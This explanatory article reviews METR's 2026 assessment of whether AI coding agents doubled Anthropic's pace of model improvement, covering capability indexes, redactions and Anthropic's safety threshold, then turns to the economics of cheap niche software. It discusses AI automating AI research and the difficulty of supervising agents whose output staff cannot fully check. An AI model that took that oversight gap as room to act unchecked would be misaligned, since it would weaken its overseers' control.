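Kwa has tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code. He argues that if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, and each line is still as valuable, then coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

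A researcher who spends half her time coding and half on other work illustrates his reasoning. If every experiment needs both in fixed proportions, making coding instant frees half her week, so she can run at most twice as many experiments and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that she had found ways to substitute code for other work, which would let her more than double her research output.

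Much of the extra code could instead be worth little. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Most of the additional code would then go into ideas that fail. Testing them has some value, but much less than the number of lines suggests.

Newer figures make it harder to treat the amount of code written as a measure of research progress. Rai reports that Anthropic told investors its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's figure for the second quarter was eight times. The two figures may not count code the same way, but if they do, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nothing in the interviews or METR's findings suggests that research sped up nearly that much.

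### From writing code to choosing experiments

What limits a lab could change as agents improve. Suppose a researcher needs 12 hours to code an experiment and four hours to choose it and interpret the results. In a 40-hour week, she gets through two and a half experiments and spends 30 of those hours coding.

An agent then takes over the coding. She spends one hour giving it instructions and three hours checking its code, and still spends four hours choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. Each experiment now takes eight hours of her time instead of 16, so she can do five a week.

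If another agent could reliably check the code, the researcher would need only five hours per experiment and could prepare eight a week. But if her share of the lab's chips were enough to run only four, choosing which four to run would matter more. She might report a twelvefold gain because getting an experiment coded would take her one hour instead of 12, but she would run only 1.6 times as many experiments as before.

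Checking agents' work already appears to be a serious problem at Anthropic, based on the company's records. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the company's research teams. A researcher with a 40-hour week would have 760 hours of agent work to supervise. If she spent half her week on it, she would have about a minute and a half for each hour of agent work, which is too little to check most of it closely.

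Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by monitoring groups of agents at once. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". It can save attention, but it also takes time, and a tool that summarises an agent's work may leave out an important mistake.

Other work at Anthropic also sped up less than coding did. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of code changes per engineer rose 5.1 times, according to Financial Express. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times, deals per salesperson 1.7 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. Deals and hires require a customer or candidate to agree, while an agent can finish a code change without waiting for anyone outside the company. These outputs differ in other ways too, and growing demand for Claude probably helped the salespeople. Still, the pattern is consistent with agents helping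 least when progress depends on other people.

METR found no limit on algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. Any of these could still have been scarce, since a lab can keep improving its models, only more slowly, while researchers wait for chips. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and was not confident in its final view. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot see which ones METR had worried about or why it stopped worrying.

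The shortage of researchers' attention may be easier to relieve than the shortage of compute. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still sped up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If agents become able to judge which results are worth a person's time, researchers could supervise far more of the agents' work. Researchers would then need more chips to run the additional experiments, and would compete with the agents for them.

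## Measurements of how fast models are improving

If coding agents have sped up AI research, models' benchmark scores should be rising faster than they used to. METR looked for this speedup using internal Anthropic data that outsiders had not seen before. Its assessment, published on November 5, 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

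There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but it is much harder to tell how much of the speedup is due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on, and improvement in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause.

### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark can't show the pace of progress over several years. By 2026, every new model may get nearly full marks on a test that was hard in 2024, while older models would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for the newest ones. A capabilities index such as Epoch AI's ECI avoids this problem by combining tests of different difficulty. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also covers models the company has not released.

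The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two:

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The number a, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of a that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Some models can lack scores on some benchmarks, as long as the models have enough benchmarks in common to link them.

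Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a harder one has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.1 for both. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

When a lab goes from 150 to 160 on the index, it gains only seven percentage points on the easier benchmark, because its model was already close to the maximum score. This still counts as much progress on the index as going from 140 to 150, since both steps add 23 points on the harder benchmark.

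The size of an index point is arbitrary. Doubling every score would double the rate of progress both before and after a given date, so the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. But if the newest benchmarks made points at the top of the scale too easy to gain, progress would seem to accelerate when it had not.

ECI points are easier to interpret alongside METR's time horizon at 80% success, which is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of that horizon. If that relationship holds, a steady gain of 15 points a year would double the horizon about every four months.

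### Telling a steeper trend from a jump

Researchers measure acceleration by plotting each model's score against its date. They fit one straight line to the models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divide the second slope by the first. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread that redraws METR's chart of AECI scores several ways, gives the chart's current slope as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year.

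A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster rate of improvement. Suppose a lab gains 15 points a year and finishes a model every three months. Halfway through the year it switches to a much larger model, which adds 10 points at once, and then continues to gain 15 points a year. Its five models from the start to the end of the year score 0, 3.75, 17.5, 21.25 and 25 points above the starting level. The best-fit straight line through these scores rises by 27 points a year, so the lab appears to be improving 1.8 times as fast, although its underlying pace never changed.

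Models after the jump help to distinguish the two cases. If the lab's pace is unchanged, they will follow a line no steeper than the old one, and the jump will be obvious after a year or two.

Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a family of Anthropic models larger than Opus, may have been a jump of this kind. Thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. METR had scores for later models that the public had not seen.

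### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

METR held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for internal models and sample answers to the tasks. METR's list, which Thezvi reproduces, also includes records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, chip utilisation, headcount, spending on agents and the contributions of particular staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback,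 so the assessment was less independent of the company than an audit would be.

The most important additions to the public record were three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR included them in its estimate of how fast Anthropic had been improving its models since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate.

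| METR's estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | around 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval accounts for the small number of models and the scatter in their scores, but not for uncertainty about METR's method. The range in the second row shows how much the result depends on that method. At 1.1 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about 13 months' worth of progress in the past year, which is hardly an acceleration, while at 2.9 times it would have made nearly three years' worth.

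Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic.

Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models. A few recent models can therefore move the estimate noticeably.

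They may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. Dprkay thinks each pair probably came from the same pretrained model. If so, each pair provides little more evidence about the trend than one model would.

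Dprkay expected to find a large jump at Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration. Dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a jump alone, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. This informal analysis of a published chart still shows a substantial acceleration when Mythos is treated as a special case.

### How METR attributed the acceleration

METR explains in its summary (which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. For Anthropic to speed up anyway, something else would probably have had to grow remarkably fast.

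METR is confident that training compute, the simplest candidate explanation, did not make the trend steeper. Anthropic's training compute grew, but it had also grown steadily during the earlier trend. Compute would have had to grow faster than before to steepen the trend.

In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. If AECI points are worth the same, an extra 14 points a year would take about three extra doublings of compute a year. By this rough estimate, a lab whose training compute had been tripling annually would have had to start increasing it about 26-fold a year. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed such a change.

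The compute that Anthropic uses for experiments could still be a cause of the acceleration, since METR's published statement does not rule it out. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI. Growth in inputs and help from AI may also overlap as explanations, because labs now use part of their research compute to run coding agents.

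METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the assessment, lists a hiring spree, a large amount of new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says that none of them can explain why the faster pace has lasted so long. AI use, by contrast, kept growing throughout 2026, and METR thinks the share of the acceleration due to AI grew too.

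METR guessed that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, meaning the extra progress rather than all progress. It could publish only part of its reasoning. The staff's own reports suggest large gains, which is consistent with METR's guess, but they provide little evidence about the company as a whole.

This gain came mostly from people working with agents. Responding to the assessment in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

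### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public can read METR's main conclusions, the AECI estimates and short accounts of the interviews and surveys, but not the detailed analysis of bottlenecks or most of the evidence behind the 80% figure. Publishing everything would not have settled every question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project judged that the pace had roughly doubled.

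McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method but a weaker one for withholding how much the method contributed, although METR notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

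Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress, and contrasts them with the detailed figures OpenAI has published on its agents' work. Thezvi would also have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none.

### OpenAI's acceleration in 2024

Another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress comes from the public ECI. The writer nostalgebraist described it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, soon after METR's assessment came out.

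In mid-to-late 2024, the best score on the index began to rise about twice as fast as before. A breakdown by lab shows that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. It coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed the acceleration to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough to have caused it.

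Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, not in 2024. The change is visible in the public index without any internal models. The data are sparse, but the change looks much like OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling and the trend roughly straight before and after. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic got the benefits of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

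OpenAI's models kept improving at the faster rate long after reasoning models appeared. A new training method can apparently steepen a lab's trend for a year or more, rather than causing a jump that then fades. This seriously weakens the argument that only AI can explain why the acceleration has lasted.

If a new training method caused Anthropic's speedup, its slope should stay near the new level and eventually flatten as the method's gains run out. If AI is instead speeding up research more and more, the slope should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily, should speed up a second time.

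The public index shows no clear sign of a second acceleration at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But that estimate came before METR's assessment and could not include Anthropic's unreleased models. METR lists some signs that growth rates have recently risen further, though it does not say publicly how strong they are.

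METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, which would make any later return to normal look like an acceleration. Naam similarly says that much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up with the leading models. A lab that is behind can copy ideas that others have already shown to work, but this gets harder once it is in front.

The public scores support AI no more strongly than a late start with reasoning training as the main cause of the acceleration. METR also had data on Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning, which could help distinguish between the two explanations, and it concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration in October. Anyone without those data has to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

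An industry's combined growth rate can rise even when no individual company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies Todd counted, which exclude Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The total grew faster mainly because Anthropic's share of it increased. Similarly, the best score on a capabilities index can start rising faster when a fast-improving lab overtakes a slower one.

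### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours, by the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

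Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI below that factor of two. The private version was less certain, stating that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

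METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to call the result roughly two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had published a lower figure than METR considered accurate, which makes it less likely that METR's result simply reflects Anthropic's enthusiasm for its own products.

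METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's later estimates did not clearly settle whether the company had crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The later Haiku card put it at 1.7 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

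Other readings than hers are possible, because the threshold concerns the effect of AI, while 1.9 is the total acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But Anthropic's staff already used some AI before October 2025, so a comparison with research done entirely without AI would give a higher number. Both approaches are defensible, and under either one the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough that Anthropic could be above or below the threshold.

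A threshold of exactly two is therefore hard to use as a warning. Anthropic would have to train many more models to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, and by then it could be well past the threshold. To have its security measures in place in time, a company would have to act while its estimate is still comfortably below two.

### Benchmark scores and everyday research

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. The AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR is less sure how the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. Progress on that work could be slower if labs mostly improve what they can score. But METR also mentions evidence that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

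Naam argues that the difference between benchmarks and real work is enormous, citing data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI first published its agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths in September 2026. Google DeepMind then released a similar chart with Gemini Argon, and in November OpenAI published a longer series with more detail and a revised method. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. OpenAI's agents reached the same success rate on 16-minute tasks, after Naam adjusted the figure for unclear requests and faulty tools.

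Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google (about six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours). Part of the gap was expected, because METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

The 80% success requirement may account for some of it. If one request in ten is impossible to fulfil as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on shorter tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but nobody knows exactly how common they are. As with OpenAI's earlier figures, the results also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

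A low level of performance does not contradict METR's finding about the rate of improvement. An agent that can reliably do only 16-minute tasks could still be improving twice as fast as its predecessors did. Naam's more relevant evidence is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-task horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research.

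However, Naam compares OpenAI with forecasts, while METR compares Anthropic with its own past. OpenAI's agents could fall far short of a forecast and still be improving faster than they did in 2024. Checking this would require OpenAI's success rates on comparable tasks from 2024, but the series it published in September starts in January 2026. Naam wrote after METR's assessment appeared and accepts that Anthropic's index accelerated, though he had none of the internal data behind it.

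His comparison matters more for judging how much a doubled pace would achieve. If capabilities on real research tasks grow much more slowly than index scores, a year that brings two years of progress on the AECI may bring much less than two years of progress towards automating research. Better tests would help, but they are becoming harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

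### Whether the pace will rise further

METR did not see evidence of "significant bottlenecks which would prevent further capabilities progress" in the next 12 months. This does not rule out limits that would keep progress from speeding up. But because METR observed neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, it sees a significant risk that better models will accelerate progress further, though it says it may be missing important bottlenecks.

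The AECI trend does not yet show feedback that would make progress accelerate by itself. A single change from 15 to 29 points a year is consistent with a lab finding a better way of working and then continuing at the new rate. In a self-sustaining loop, each gain in capability would raise the rate again, so the line would keep bending upwards. Three unreleased models from four months are too few to tell a straight line from a slightly curved one.

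In a post that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index had been rising for only about six months when Anthropic published it, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic intended to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. The analysis would also cover new security measures and where the company stands against its safety policy. Separate trends for pretraining and reinforcement learning would be the most useful addition, because they could show whether Anthropic's acceleration began with a new way of training models or with AI doing more of the research.

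## Why cheaper code should produce more small programs

Besides speeding up research, coding agents make niche software worth writing. A program costs about the same to write whether ten people use it or ten million, so when code gets cheaper, a program needs fewer users to justify writing it. How far that number falls depends on the cost of maintenance, which agents may reduce by less than the cost of writing.

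### The fixed cost of a program

A program is worth writing if its users' total benefit exceeds the cost of building it and keeping it working. The smallest audience that justifies it is therefore

users needed = (cost of building + cost of upkeep) / benefit per user

Suppose each user gains $10 over the life of a program. If the program costs $50,000 to build and nothing to maintain, it needs 5,000 users to justify its cost. If agents cut the cost of building to $500, it needs only 50. If it also needs $2,000 of upkeep that agents do not reduce, the thresholds become 5,200 and 250 users, so making the code a hundred times cheaper lowers the required audience only about 21-fold.

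$2,000 is very low for business software. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that 60 to 80% of an application's lifetime cost comes after initial development. The last two rows of the table apply that rule to the program that costs $50,000 to build.

| Upkeep over the program's life | Users needed if building costs $50,000 | Users needed if building costs $500 | Reduction |
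|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5,000 | 50 | 100-fold |
| $2,000 | 5,200 | 250 | 21-fold |
| $75,000 (60% of the original lifetime cost) | 12,500 | 7,550 | 1.7-fold |
| $200,000 (80% of the original lifetime cost) | 25,000 | 20,050 | 1.2-fold |

Cheaper code makes little difference to programs that need a lot of maintenance, just as faster coding does little for a project when most of the time goes to other work. Klotz expects agents to take over some maintenance, such as routine bug fixes, but thinks people will still have to oversee security and adapt programs to new requirements. The argument that cheaper code will lead to much more new software is therefore strongest for programs that need little maintenance.

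A lower threshold also produces new programs only if there are unmet needs between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the threshold falls from an audience of 5,200 people to 250, and 100 unmet needs have an audience of at least 5,200. If the number of needs with at least a given audience grows tenfold each time that audience shrinks tenfold, 2,080 needs have an audience of at least 250. The 1,980 newly viable programs would then average about 800 users each. If the number of needs grew only threefold each time, there would be about 330 newly viable programs.

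Nobody has counted unmet needs, but there are data on the popularity of existing programs. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, ranked projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by how many users had starred them. Their estimate implies that lowering the required number of stars tenfold brings in about 12 times as many projects. At that ratio, a 21-fold lower threshold would make about 27 times as many programs viable. This is only a rough guide, because stars measure attention to existing programs and the ratio is far higher among the most popular projects.

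An expensive program can also be worth building for a few users if each gains a lot. Alderson, a software developer, gives the example of a company turning its spreadsheets into proper applications. At $50,000 each, it would convert only the essential ones, but at $5,000 it would convert many more. For a team of five, each person would need to gain $1,000 to cover the lower price, compared with $10,000 at the higher one. Alderson guesses that every organisation has hundreds of such spreadsheets, but offers no data.

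### Products, internal tools and personal programs

Niche software includes products for small markets, internal tools for one organisation, and programs for one person or household. Cheaper code should increase the number of personal programs most, because writing the code makes up most of their cost.

A product for a small market also has to reach strangers and persuade them to pay. In *An app can be a home-cooked meal*, Robin Sloan (2020) describes Tapstack, an app for sending photos and short videos with a single tap. His family used it for years, and one of its designers told him it seemed especially popular with families who lived far apart. But Tapstack never asked its users for money, and it shut down in 2019. A program can fail even if it is worth more to its users than it costs, because its maker may collect too little of that value.

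An internal tool does not need to attract customers. *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neurosurgeon, with help from an IT analyst, customised the patient records software that his department used. They built a faster interface for neurosurgery appointments, which a company selling to every hospital in the country would have had little reason to make. Such tools can also make new work practical, as Anthropic's staff said AI assistance did for them. Even a tiny organisation can have a use for its own software. *Welcome to puzzlespace* (Sloan, 2025) mentions a short script that manages the annual subscriptions for Sloan's olive oil company.

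When Tapstack closed, Sloan wrote a replacement, BoopSnoop, for four people in his family. The app has no login system because its users are known in advance, and no screen for managing contacts because they never change. It took him about a week. He spent roughly half of it on the procedures for getting an app onto an iPhone, so an agent that only wrote the code would have saved him at most about half a week.

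### Shirky, Sloan and Litt

The idea that small programs could become normal long predates coding agents. In *Situated Software*, Shirky (2004) described programs that his students at New York University had written for one another. Two students made a site for rating the professors in their department of about 200 students, and the site received more than a thousand votes within a day. A national site with many more features had existed for years, but nobody in the department had used it.

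Shirky noticed that programs for a known group can leave out much of what makes software expensive. For example, one student project coordinated group purchases. A public version would have needed some protection against people who did not pay, but the students planned to let everyone in the group see who owed money. He argued that developers had needed a large audience because software was expensive, and that it was expensive partly because it had to serve a large audience.

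He also questioned the assumption that software should last. He wrote that people expect a program to work for years partly because it cost so much to make, so they should mind less about throwing away a cheap one. This partly addresses the problem of upkeep, since the owner of a $500 tool that stops working after a year may prefer to replace it rather than maintain it.

The following year, *Situated Software and The Long Tail of Software* (McMullan, 2005) connected Shirky's essay with the "long tail", the idea that many niche products can together rival the market share of a few hits. But small programs did not become routine. More than twenty years after Shirky's essay, Litt and colleagues still called the neurosurgeon's story an exception. They blamed closed applications and app stores as well as the difficulty of programming.

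Sloan, who quotes Shirky, was less interested in markets. He compares himself to a home cook who cooks for people he loves and has no ambition to run a restaurant. In *Five years of home-cooked apps* (Sloan, 2025), he says that AI has "turbocharged" the idea, but he has come to value control most. BoopSnoop changes only when his family wants it to, whereas commercial apps keep changing in ways their users did not ask for. By February 2022 he had added one feature, at his mother's request.

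Geoffrey Litt, who studies how people can reshape the software they use, applied the idea to language models in *Malleable software in the age of LLMs* (Litt, 2023). He predicted that all computer users would soon be able to create small programs. They might have AI write dozens of scripts a day, or a whole application for a single task. In January 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Litt argued that today's software industry rests on the assumption that code is expensive, which makes it sensible to develop a program centrally and sell copies. He wrote that if code became a hundred times cheaper, the choice between building software and buying it would often reverse.

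Litt and his co-authors later warned that cheap code would not be enough. They compared an AI system that writes code to a talented assistant chef in a food court, where customers can only order from the menu. The system can write a new calendar program, but it often cannot add a button to a closed one the user already has. People could end up with many small programs that do not work together.

### Building instead of buying

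If a company can have its own software written cheaply, it may stop paying for someone else's. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, compare building with buying one task at a time, because a customer does not need to reproduce a whole product. A company that uses an image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds needs only those functions. The cost of building them includes writing and checking the code, moving the company's data, hosting, maintenance and expected failures. If the company buys, it pays the price of the product plus the costs of setting it up, administering it and being tied to the seller.

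Suppose a subscription costs $1,000 a year, and a company could build its own tool for $500 and maintain it for three years for $2,000. Building would save $500 over the three years. But the seller can use agents too, and it spreads its costs over all its customers. If a hundred companies each built the same tool, they would spend $250,000 in total on work that a single seller could do once for far less. The seller could lower its three-year price to $2,400 and probably keep all its customers.

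Building software therefore makes most sense for companies whose needs differ from what existing products offer. For common needs, the main effect of cheaper code may be lower software prices. Malo and colleagues suggest that sellers could face pressure to cut prices before they lose any customers.

The evidence for a shift from buying software to building it is mixed. In a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build one internally. This figure does not show how much money the organisations saved or whether the tools they built were any good. Retool, which sells software for building internal tools, reports in *Build vs buy* that 35% of teams had replaced at least one product, but it surveyed its own customers and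 other builders.

American investment figures show no shift toward companies writing their own software. Malo and colleagues found that in-house software fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. However, the official figures value in-house software by its developers' pay, so they would not include the extra output if a team built twice as much for the same pay.

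Malo and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Among respondents who built software in-house, 77% wrote small scripts and 63% wrote tools for their team, but only 19% said they were replacing a paid vendor. This suggests that most niche software supplements the software companies buy rather than replacing it.

Klotz expects companies to build simple utilities and applications that set them apart from competitors, and to keep buying regulated and critical systems. A company that builds its own payroll system, for example, can't blame a vendor if the system violates the law. His analysis is theoretical, but it gives good reasons to doubt that agents will soon destroy the market for business software. Investors took that possibility seriously in early 2026, when an index of software companies fell about 25% in three months.

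### Private copies of shared software

Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code. Users who improve a program have traditionally sent their changes back to its maintainers, who look after the shared version. Cheaper code makes it easier for users to keep a private fork instead, which is a separate copy whose changes they don't share.

Saffron's *The age of personalized software* gives an example from the Linux program Hyprland. Its window for choosing what to share on a video call was confusing, and somebody had reported the problem in 2022. Saffron thought a proper solution would take an experienced programmer a week. In late 2025, he made one with coding agents in about an hour. But he knew little about the programming tools involved and did not want the maintainer to spend hours reviewing machine-written code, so he did not share it.

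If more than about 40 users each spent an hour on the same repair, they would together spend more than the week a shared solution would have taken. Each would also have to update their copy whenever Hyprland changed. But in three years nobody had put in that week of work, so for Saffron the alternative to a private repair was probably no repair.

Koren and colleagues describe a more serious risk. Many maintainers share their work because users' attention brings them reputation, job offers or paying customers. When an agent chooses and installs open-source components, its user may never read their documentation or report a bug. In the economists' model, maintainers then earn less from each user and share fewer programs, so users can end up worse off even though AI has made everyone more productive. Small programs would also become harder to make, since they depend heavily on shared components.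 Sloan doubts that he could have made BoopSnoop without an open-source camera component.

Their main example is Tailwind, a popular kit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though more people were using Tailwind. This shows that a project's income can fall while its use grows, but one company's troubles are not enough to show that open source as a whole will shrink.

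The model gives the opposite result if only professional developers use agents and other users still deal with projects directly. Agents then lower the cost of development without reducing maintainers' rewards, so there is more open-source software, and it is better on average. The outcome depends on how much agents replace direct contact between maintainers and the people who reward them. Projects that rely on service contracts with large companies may be less affected.

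*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that less collaborative open-source projects tended to use AI more heavily. That fits the worry about private work, but another explanation may be that people working alone have more use for an agent.

Maintainers can also make private forks less attractive. Saffron recommends clear guidelines and tests that are easy to run, so agents write code a project might accept. Jeremy Morrell, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests that developers maintain a reliable core and let users add AI-written extensions that cannot damage it. Everyone would then share the core, which needs the most care, and unusual requirements would stay in the extensions.

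### Finding, trusting and maintaining programs

When programs are plentiful, users may have more trouble finding a good one than getting one written. If finding and testing an existing program takes an hour, and an agent could write one in the same time, a user has little reason to search. This could produce thousands of nearly identical programs with one user each.

In *Software's YouTube Moment is Happening Now*, Acharya (2026), an investor with a financial interest in such companies, compares cheap code to the cheap cameras and free distribution that filled YouTube with amateur videos. The comparison helps explain why the number of programs might grow, but it is less helpful on whether people can trust them. A viewer can tell within a minute that a video is bad and loses only that minute, whereas a bad accounting program can look fine for a year before its user discovers that it miscalculated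 the taxes.

Litt recognised in 2023 that a skilled programmer can correct an AI system's mistakes, but a novice may not notice them. He was not too worried, because people already run much of their work on messy spreadsheets full of errors. That reasoning is fair for a workout timer but less reassuring for a company, where a tool can expose customers' data. In Retool's survey, 60% of builders had released tools without their IT department's oversight in the past year.

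Small programs can partly avoid the problem of trust because their users often know who made them. Sloan's mother, for example, does not have to worry that BoopSnoop will sell her photos. But Shirky pointed out that this closeness also commits developers to supporting their users, and an internal tool can become a burden when the only employee who understands it leaves. Agents might help a successor understand the code, as Alderson says they have helped him with old projects whose developers had left, but they cannot recover the reasons behind it if nobody wrote them down.

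### Agents that do the task without a program

If AI systems become capable enough, people may not need small programs at all. Someone could give an agent their receipts to sort every month instead of having it build a tool to sort them. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products. They found no alternative to QuillBot, which rewords text, that had been created since coding agents arrived. They suggest that general assistants may cover some of this work, though they did not measure it.

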